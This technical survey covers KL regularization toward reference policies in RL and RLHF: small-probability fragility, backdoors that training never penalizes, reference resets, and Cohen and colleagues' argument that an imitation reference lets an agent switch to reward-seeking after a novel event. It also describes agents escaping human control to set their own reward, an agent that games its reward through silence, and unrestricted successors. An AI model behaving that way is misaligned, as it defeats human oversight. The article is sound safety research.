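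TV(πᵦ, πᵦ′) ≤ exp(R/β) · TV(π₀, π₀′)

The constant here is 485 million, however, and no finite constant covers Q-values of every size. In practice, the policy jumps.

Proportional changes in the reference probabilities are much less dangerous. Changing the logarithm of every reference probability by at most ε has the same effect as changing every Q-value by at most βε, so it moves the policy by at most ε/2 at any temperature. If every reference probability is within 10% of its intended value, the policy moves by no more than about 0.05. A developer therefore needs to know the reference's small probabilities to within a modest factor, but ordinary tests on samples measure only the larger ones.

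DPO, which trains directly on human comparisons, has a related weakness because it treats β log(π/π₀) as the reward the policy implies for a response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this quantity is undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small. If the reference gives a response a probability of 10⁻⁹ when 10⁻⁶ would be right, the implied reward at β = 0.1 is too high by 0.69.

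Some newer methods, such as SimPO and ORPO, therefore drop the reference policy, and MRPO averages over several. The arithmetic mean of two references gives each action at least half the higher of its two probabilities. This preserves behaviour that only one reference has, whether good or bad.

### Bad behaviour that the reward does not measure

When two responses earn equal reward, the regularized optimum keeps the reference policy's odds between them at every temperature. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the optimum as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward. A flat reward produces no tilt, so the optimum keeps any fault in the reference that the reward does not measure.

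Such a fault can even become more common. Suppose a model writes code that passes its tests 20% of the time, and 5% of the passing programs contain a security hole that the tests miss. At first, 1% of its answers are passing programs with a hole. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 otherwise, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy passes almost every time, and that share rises to 5%. Reducing it to one in a million would require a reward that detects the hole and deducts about 1.09 for it.

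*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, so does the regularized optimum. The paper presents this as a benefit because it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs. But it also means that no finite reduction in reward can fully remove a bad behaviour.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a fault in the reference policy can persist even when the reward measures human preferences perfectly. They want a model's answers to match the spread of human preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges. In the standard model of comparisons, the rewards differ by log(7/3). With a uniform reference and temperature β = 1, the regularized optimum recommends apples 70% of the time, as intended. If the reference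 already recommends apples 90% of the time, the optimum does so 95.5% of the time. Lowering β reduces the reference's influence but exaggerates the majority's preference. At β = 0.1, even a uniform reference leads to apples more than 99.9% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the bias. They instead drop the reference policy and use an entropy bonus, which in practice they apply only to responses that resemble natural language. In their experiments, this reduced the KL divergence between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

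Under Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, the reference policy's preference for apples is prior knowledge worth combining with the reward, whereas Xiao and colleagues count it as bias. Which view is right depends on whether the pretrained model's preferences carry information about what people want. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that internet text contains harmful biases, such as those about demographic groups, which can persist through training on human feedback.

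*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence on misaligned base models. Its experiments varied the amount of text about AI behaviour in the pretraining data, then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining data.

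After the later training, the model that had seen extra text about misbehaving AI was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data, though more misaligned than the one trained on the extra positive text. So the later training did not simply preserve what the base model had absorbed. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because supervised fine-tuning changes the model before DPO uses it as a reference.

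Backdoors are a harder case in theory. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a code word. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the reward never penalizes the backdoor, and a policy can copy the reference on triggered prompts without scoring lower on the objective. Training might still weaken the backdoor by accident, because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

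### Good behaviour that the reference neglects

A reference can also give too little probability to a good response. If that probability is q, shifting the policy toward the response incurs a KL penalty of up to β log(1/q), which may exceed the gain in reward. Suppose a model should admit that it doesn't know an answer, and the reward for doing so is 0.5 higher than for anything else. At β = 0.1, the regularized optimal policy admits ignorance 60% of the time if the reference does so 1% of the time, but only 1.5% of the time if the reference does so 0.01% of the time.

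Training adds a practical difficulty because the agent would need about 10,000 samples to see the rarer admission once. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) also notes that the usual direction of the KL divergence concentrates probability where the reference is already confident. Reversing the direction would not add behaviour that the reference lacks.

### False certainty away from the data

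Engineers often build a reference policy by behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the network usually outputs the mean μ₀ and variance σ₀² of a normal distribution. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) show in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that this variance can collapse towards zero in states far from the demonstrations, making the reference most certain of its actions where it has little evidence for them.

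The collapse occurs because cloning maximizes the probability of the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. The objective has no term that keeps the distribution wide in other states, and the network uses its limited capacity to fit the demonstrations.

The KL divergence between two normal distributions in one dimension shows the damage:

KL(π‖π₀) = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

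Suppose the agent's mean action differs from the reference's by 0.5. This distance alone adds 12.5 nats to the KL divergence when the reference's variance σ₀² is 0.01, and 1,250 nats when it is 0.0001. The penalty's gradient contains the term β(a − μ₀)/σ₀², so it also grows without limit as the variance shrinks. Training then becomes unstable, or the agent copies poor actions in unfamiliar states.

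If the reference policy has almost no variance, the regularized optimum barely responds to the Q-values. It is then very smooth, but it keeps repeating an action that the reference chose without evidence. The Lipschitz bound does not prevent this, because it only limits how much the policy changes when the Q-values change.

To test the mechanism in simulated robot tasks, Rudner and colleagues fixed the mean of a reference policy so that it achieved 60% of the best possible return. They then set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients grew sharply, and the agents learned slowly or not at all. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

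Setting a minimum variance stops the penalty from growing without limit, but the reference still pulls the agent towards poor actions in unfamiliar states. Rudner and colleagues already used a floor of about 0.01 for their neural-network references. Adding an entropy term to the cloning objective or combining several networks did not reliably keep the variance from collapsing either.

One remedy is to use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. One experiment tested this on a task where a simulated hand must open a door, using reference policies with the same mean actions but different variances. Agents trained with neural-network variances succeeded at most 20% of the time and later deteriorated, while those trained with the Gaussian process variance succeeded almost every time. Since the means were identical, the variance must account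 for the difference.

The full method reached a stable 90% success rate on this task within 100,000 interactions, a quarter of what a leading alternative needed. In a simulated running task, it learned as well from one demonstration as from fifteen. The extra computation grew with the size of the data set. An epoch of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 data points, and 47 instead of 12 with 15,000.

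For safety, this remedy has a drawback. A wide reference lets the agent follow its Q-values in unfamiliar states, which helps if the Q-values are good. If they are wrong there too, the agent has little protection. (A Bayesian imitator that represents its uncertainty has a similar weakness in novel situations.)

### Imperfect human play as a reference

A flawed reference can still be useful if the reward exposes its faults. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed this for board games in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their references were neural networks that imitate human moves but often play worse than the people they imitate. The agent searched ahead for better moves, with a penalty for departing from the network's choices.

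The chess and Go experiments used a standard form of tree search, which penalizes KL(π₀‖π). The table shows how often each method's preferred move matched the human's move. The reference policies for chess are Maia networks, each trained on games by players of a particular rating.

| Reference | Network alone | Search, best penalty tested | Search, weakest penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
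| Chess, rating 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The agent predicted human moves only slightly better than the network alone, but it was a much stronger player. With some settings, it won more than 90% of games against the network while still predicting human moves better. When the penalty was too weak, the agent's moves became less human-like than the network's.

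Jacob and colleagues also tested Diplomacy without conversation, a seven-player game where players compete for territory but must cooperate to succeed. They penalized KL(π‖π₀). At β = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much as that network. At β = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than unregularized search and predicted human moves about 6% better. In games among a mixed group of agents, the β = 0.001 agent had an average score of 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for unregularized search and 7.9% for pure imitation. The standard error was 0.7 points for each search agent, so the advantage over unregularized search is uncertain.

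The approach also works when the agent learns from its own games. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept a human-imitation reference policy fixed throughout self-play training. Two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Their average scores were 27% and 26%, and they ranked first and third by rating. An agent trained by self-play without human data averaged 13%. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

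Agents that started from a human-trained network but had no penalty for departing from human play drifted away from it during training and scored much worse against a simulated population. Diplodocus needed only a weak penalty on its own moves, with β = 0.0001 after the first turn. During planning, it assumed that other players might stay much closer to the human reference, with β up to 0.1.

These games suit KL regularization unusually well. The score is the true reward, so a human blunder loses points and the value estimates can reflect that. Human players also play most sensible moves with reasonable probability, and resembling them is useful in itself when the other players are human. The results therefore provide little evidence about a reference whose faults do not affect the score.

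### Moving the reference

If the original reference holds the agent back, a developer can replace it during training. ProRL, a method for training reasoning models, periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL's developers added resets because the KL penalty towards a fixed reference came to dominate the objective after a few hundred steps, and learning stalled.

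At the optimum, resets are equivalent to a lower temperature, by the same calculation as for the moving references discussed earlier. If the agent reaches the regularized optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) and normalizes it, so after k rounds

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(kr/β) = π₀ · exp( r/(β/k) )

A single run with the original reference and temperature β/k has the same optimum.

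Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that resets can give a higher true reward. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the true reward and to label the data for a smaller proxy. In one comparison, they used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps and β = 0.06 without resets. By step 1,200, where they expected the two settings to match, the proxy rewards were similar but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The table shows how often the large reward model preferred each model's summary to a reference summary.

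| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, none of the fixed β values tested matched the resets. Lowering the temperature to β/k in round k while keeping the original reference helped, but fell short of the resets. The two methods are equivalent only at the optimum, so the difference must come from the path that training takes.

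Ackermann and colleagues propose that resets lead training towards flat regions, where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect the reward. In their runs, the gradient and the proxy's errors on the model's current responses both shrank late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, so the next round began with a more accurate proxy. Their supporting theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly between similar actions. These assumptions fit language models only loosely.

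Their other results are less favourable to resets. On a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as judge, resets won 17.4% of comparisons at 0.5 billion parameters, against 16.9% for a fixed KL penalty. Resets did worse than the penalty at 1.5 billion (27.1% against 27.6%) and at 3 billion (49.2% against 52.8%). Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole 1.5-billion pipeline twice. Resets lost once and won once, and the win came with the most accurate reward model, when there was less need for protection from a wrong reward.

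### What protection a moving reference loses

After k rounds with resets of the reference policy, the limit on how much more likely an event can become loosens from exp(R/β) to exp(kR/β), where R is the range of the rewards, and soon becomes too loose to rule anything out.

Suppose a bad response has a probability of one in a million under the original reference, and the reward overrates it by 0.5 compared with every other response. At β = 0.1, each round multiplies its odds by 148:

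| Round | Probability of the bad response | KL from the previous reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 13.8 |

The divergences between successive references add up to 2.7 nats, but the final policy is 13.8 nats from the original. A developer who monitors only the current penalty would greatly underestimate how far the model has moved, so the divergence from the original model is worth recording even when training no longer penalizes it.

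At the optimum, resets increase the probability of good, highly rewarded behaviour that the original reference neglected. They also weaken the protection against wrong rewards, because the calculation depends only on the reward, whether or not it is correct. Resets do not remove faults that the reward fails to measure. When two responses earn equal reward, the factor exp(kr/β) is the same for both, so their odds at the optimum stay at the original reference's value however many resets there are.

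One compromise is to penalize departure from both the original reference and the current policy. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) give the original reference a share w of the total weight β and the current policy the rest. The effective reference is then a blend of the two policies, and it shifts as the agent learns. He, Qu and colleagues argue that this lets the agent reach good responses that the original reference rarely gives.

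They added both penalties to PPO and trained models to give helpful answers. A larger language model chose the new answers over the initial model's 88% to 90% of the time, depending on the variant, compared with 81% for standard PPO. The new method also earned more reward at the same KL divergence from the initial model, so moving further from that model does not fully explain its advantage.

Unlike full resets, the blend permanently limits how far the policy can move, because repeated updates with the same rewards settle at the regularized optimum for temperature wβ. With β = 0.1 and w = 0.5, the temperature is 0.05, and the overrated response in the example settles at a probability of 2.2%. With w = 0.25, it settles at 99.8%, the same probability as after four resets.

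## When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

The argument for staying close to a trusted policy assumes that the KL penalty measures distance from that policy. The trusted policy is usually the behavior of a group of people, and nobody can write down their action probabilities. Developers instead train a model to imitate the people and use it as the reference. Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution can remove most of the protection, even if the people are entirely trustworthy and the model learns from them by ideal Bayesian reasoning.

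### Small divergences that do not add up

Imitation learning trains a model to give high probability to the actions the trusted policy takes, which makes KL(trusted‖imitator) small. Regularization then keeps KL(policy‖imitator) small. Safety depends on KL(policy‖trusted), which can be large even when the other two are small, because KL divergence has no triangle inequality.

Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose the trusted policy never chooses heads, the imitator chooses heads 0.5% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and KL(trusted‖imitator) is only 0.005 nats. But KL(policy‖trusted) is infinite, because the agent sometimes chooses heads and the trusted policy never does. It would still be infinite if the imitator chose heads only once in a billion tosses.

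The problem arises even without an exact zero. Suppose the trusted policy takes a disastrous action with probability 10⁻¹², and the imitator gives it 10⁻⁶. The difference adds about a millionth of a nat to KL(trusted‖imitator), far too little to notice in training. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty towards the trusted policy would keep the action's probability below 0.000003%, while the same penalty towards the imitator would allow up to 2.2%.

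### What a Bayesian imitator cannot rule out

A careful learner has good reason to leave such probabilities too high, because it can't be sure what people would do in situations where it has never seen them.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise for a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many models of the demonstrator (the trusted policy), weighting each model by its prior plausibility and how well it has predicted so far. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that includes every computable model and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

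Now consider an event that has never happened before and that a short program can recognize, such as the first email to the White House. Take any model of the demonstrator and modify its program. Until the event occurs, the modified program makes the same predictions as the original. Afterwards it predicts that the demonstrator will pursue the agent's reward almost optimally. The modification adds at most

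Δ = K(event) + K(reward) + K(target) + d

bits. Here K(reward) is the complexity of the reward function, and K(target) is the complexity of a number that specifies how much reward the policy must reach. The constant d covers the code that searches for such a policy and switches to it.

The modified model therefore has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the original. Both models make identical predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of earlier data can change this ratio. Every model has a modified version of this kind, and together these versions hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when the event happens. Since the imitator averages over all models, it gives every later sequence of actions a probability of at least

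imitator(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · optimizer(actions)

where the optimizer is the almost optimal policy. The log-ratio of the two probabilities is then at most Δ log 2, and so is its average:

KL(optimizer‖imitator) ≤ Δ log 2 ≈ 0.69 Δ nats

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.)

This bound does not depend on the demonstrator's behaviour, so it holds however safe the demonstrator is. It also does not depend on how long the agent goes on optimizing. Only the switch to the optimizer uses KL budget, and the agent can then follow the optimizer for the rest of its life. The agent can also copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs, without using any of the budget. If the budget is large enough for the switch, the best policy within the budget gets at least as much reward as the optimizer.

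The theorem concerns reward, so it is a reason to worry about harm only if nearly maximal reward requires behaviour that people would not want. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can get maximal reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting its own reward signal. They also cite theoretical work in which optimal policies tend to seek power, and in which optimizing an incomplete measure of what people value can be arbitrarily bad.

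### Why more data barely helps

More demonstrations affect the bound only through K(event). As the record of past behaviour grows, the simplest events have already happened, and the agent has to wait for a slightly more complex one. The bound therefore gives little reason to expect more demonstrations to make larger KL budgets safe, even though they make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations.

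Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "it is now step T", because however much time has passed, some later step can be described very briefly, for example as a power of ten or a tower of powers.

Some of these simple steps are too far in the future for any real agent to reach, but this limit on the safe budget also grows slowly over realistic periods. The next power of ten is at most ten times the present step, and a program can specify it by its exponent. Going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles the exponent, which adds one or two bits to its description. A million times as much data therefore raises the limit by only about one nat.

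Recurring situations are more favourable for imitation. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves performance guarantees for behaviour cloning in finite and linear Markov decision processes. The proof assumes a minimum probability for actions to keep KL divergences under control. A reference with such a minimum gives every action some chance of being taken, so the guarantees support good average performance more than the avoidance of rare disasters.

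### A limit on total variation does worse

Total variation distance, unlike KL divergence, is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but these properties don't make it a better choice when the reference is an imitation. A limit on total variation distance fails even when the reference is the trusted policy itself because, as mentioned earlier, the agent adds probability only to actions that are optimal for its reward.

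Cohen and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument. Suppose the best policy within the limit had added probability to a suboptimal action. Moving a little of that probability to an optimal action would increase the reward without increasing the total variation distance, so the original policy could not have been the best one.

With a limit of 0.05, the agent can put 5% of its probability on whichever action earns the most reward, even if the trusted policy would never take that action. A finite KL limit would rule this out.

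### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, as the reference. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a separate model scored how positive the student's words were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

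They first tried the usual penalty with a fixed weight. Whenever the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and when they raised the weight enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy that enforces a KL budget for the whole episode by mixing its own token probabilities with Mixtral's. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four as insufficiently optimized because it earned much less reward than the others.

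The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty line from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which the scoring model rates as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of the budget early on to establish the silence, and continuing it then added very little KL divergence. It also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, the agent could not achieve complete silence, but it used almost its whole budget moving the conversation toward it.

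GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimized teacher, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model over 10-nat agent | 84.7% ± 4.1 | 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| Base model over 20-nat agent | 88.7% ± 3.6 | 96.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent over 20-nat agent | 82.3% ± 4.3 | 85.7% ± 4.0 |

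Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length without changing the total KL budget, which halved the divergence per token. The 10-nat agents produced empty lines about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents produced them more often. This fits the theory, in which a switch in behavior adds to the divergence only once but benefits the agent for the rest of the episode.

The experiment supports several steps of the argument. Mixtral gave appreciable probability to silence, a simple behaviour that real teachers would rarely show, and reinforcement learning found and amplified it. The experiment doesn't test whether nearly optimal policies are simple in general. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The conversations also contained no unprecedented event of the kind the theorem requires.

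The experiment also doesn't show how much of the failure came from imitation, because a budget of 10 nats is loose even with a perfect reference, as the earlier limits on rare events showed. Cohen and colleagues reply that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations (about exp(-10)) would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent must be more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text. That frequency is a guess about the training data, and the argument works best for an agent that is nearly always silent. If an agent fell into such a silence in half of its conversations, the same frequency would imply a divergence of only about 4.3 nats.

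### A pessimistic imitator

As a remedy, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns it, where a Bayesian imitator would use the average. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

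Suppose that two models remain plausible, with equal weight, and that model A happens to be correct:

| Action | Model A (correct) | Model B | Bayesian average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the customer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Delete the account | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.10 |

If deleting the account earns 1 more than either alternative, an agent with β = 0.1 and a KL penalty towards the average deletes it 99.8% of the time. If the reference is the minimum instead, the agent never deletes it. Adding a far-fetched model can raise the average probability of an action but not the minimum, so the modified models in the theorem no longer help the agent.

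The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the correct model has prior weight w, it stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − c/w.

As long as it does, the minimum is never higher than the demonstrator's true probability for any action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

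KL(policy‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy‖trusted)

Any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is then also within that budget of the demonstrator. All the limits that hold for a truly trusted reference therefore apply again, with the same weaknesses. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

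### What pessimism costs

The most visible drawback is that the imitator has to ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite expected sum over all time. Requests therefore become rarer, but they may never stop. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and still lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

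In the paper's simulated example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of her choices, with c = 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the theorem guarantees only that the sum of cubes is below about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in this example, although the actual sum cannot have been much more than 487.

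This result also applies to an imitator that acts alone. An agent that pursues reward may steer towards unfamiliar situations, where the models disagree and it has to ask more often.

Acting without asking for help also uses up the KL budget. If the imitator would ask for help with probability h, a policy that always acts by itself has a KL divergence of at least −log(1 − h) from the imitator at that step. At h = 1% per token, this adds up to about 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so a budget of 10 nats would be used up before the agent had improved on the imitator at all. To avoid this, the agent needs a larger budget or must sometimes ask for help instead of acting. In the extreme case, every action has a minimum probability of zero, and the agent can only ask.

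The guarantee also requires the correct model of the demonstrator to be among those considered, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. Designers have to choose c well below that model's prior weight, which they don't know. A smaller c is safer but keeps more models in the plausible set, so the models disagree more often.

Nobody can run the ideal version, because it has to compare too many models, so Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it. They suggest that an ensemble of trained networks may be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake in a new situation, and then taking their minimum is no safer than taking their average. An ensemble would need to cover every relevant possibility.

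### Objections to the argument

Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic learner that no computer can run exactly. Cohen and colleagues argue that its failures still matter because it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so systems that reason more and more carefully may fail in the same way. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they roughly share Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

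This reply makes the theorem relevant but doesn't show that it describes current models. The proof requires a set of models so broad that each one has a version that switches to reward-seeking after the event. A trained network may give such behaviour much less probability, or much more. The cloned robot policies that Rudner and colleagues studied were too certain in unfamiliar states, whereas the Bayesian imitator is too uncertain. One experiment with a silent teacher is not enough to establish whether large language models behave more like the robot policies or the Bayesian imitator.

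The size of the KL budget also matters. The budget covers the total divergence over the agent's remaining life, and 10 nats correspond to a Δ of only 14 bits. No ordinary programming language could express the search for a good policy in so little space, so the theorem does not show that such a budget is unsafe. But developers who think in terms of divergence per token may allow much more. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent that produces a million tokens has a total budget of 10,000 nats, enough for a program of about 1.8 kilobytes.

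A penalty with a fixed weight can fail in a similar way when an agent runs for a long time. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the switch adds 693 nats to the KL divergence, which is a penalty of 69 units of reward at β = 0.1. An agent that earns 0.1 more per step after the switch offsets this penalty in about 700 steps, if it does not discount later rewards. A system that restarts with each short conversation has less time to offset it.

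Readers on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection to the paper by Cohen and colleagues. People can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, without knowing how to achieve it. A system limited to what people might do would have to reject methods that no person would think of. Another reader answered that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past normal behaviour probably is too. They disagree about whether, as situations become less familiar, people's judgments of results stay reliable for longer than their habits do. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection and say that their approach aims for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", not the best possible performance.

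### Later work on caution in new situations

Cohen and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of their paper in 2025. Its abstract describes all leading language models as KL-regularized to a purely predictive model. This is no longer accurate, because several developers have dropped the KL penalty. Researchers have since proposed other ways to make an agent cautious in situations its experience doesn't cover.

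*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximizes expected reward without a KL penalty. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. After a long period of good rewards, the agent expects more of them in familiar conditions and has little to gain from anything new. A simple unprecedented event makes it assign substantial probability to worlds where every later reward is −L. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor chooses the action instead. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn from what the mentor does.

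Like the theorem about imitators, this relies on the fact that past data cannot rule out a simple change that begins with a new event. That uncertainty makes the agent stop here, whereas it allowed the agent to exploit its reference in the earlier setting.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(event) + C), for some constant C, the reward-maximizing part of the agent never triggers the event until a mentor has done so. Each extra bit of complexity therefore doubles the required L, and their performance guarantee worsens with L². Even ignoring C, protecting against events of up to 20 bits requires an L of about a million, and the guarantee then becomes informative only after more than 10³⁶ steps. The agent may learn much faster in practice, but nobody can run it exactly because it also relies on Solomonoff induction.

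Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor might then be unable to stop that successor.

Other methods are practical to run but solve a narrower problem. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen et al. (2025) use an ensemble of neural networks to represent uncertainty about the reward, then compute a policy robust to that uncertainty. Their agents behaved cautiously in every test task without safety tuning for each one. However, the method does not address uncertainty about what a trusted person would do.

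Consensus sampling is closer to the pessimistic imitator. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm for combining k models when at least s of them are safe but we don't know which. The algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in m attempts, it gives no answer.

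The chance of an unsafe response is then at most m times the average for the s safest models, whatever the other models do and however one defines "unsafe". With s = 1 and m = 1, the algorithm produces each response with exactly the minimum probability, as the pessimistic imitator does. For the two models in the table above, it gives no answer 10% of the time. Three attempts reduce this to 0.1% but triple the limit on risk. A variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) sometimes returns one of the rejected responses when all attempts fail.

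Unlike the pessimistic imitator, consensus sampling only requires drawing responses from existing models and computing the probability of each response. It does not pursue a reward, so developers would still have to combine it with reinforcement learning to use it as a reference. It also works only when the safe models give similar probabilities to the same responses. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, so the algorithm would rarely answer.
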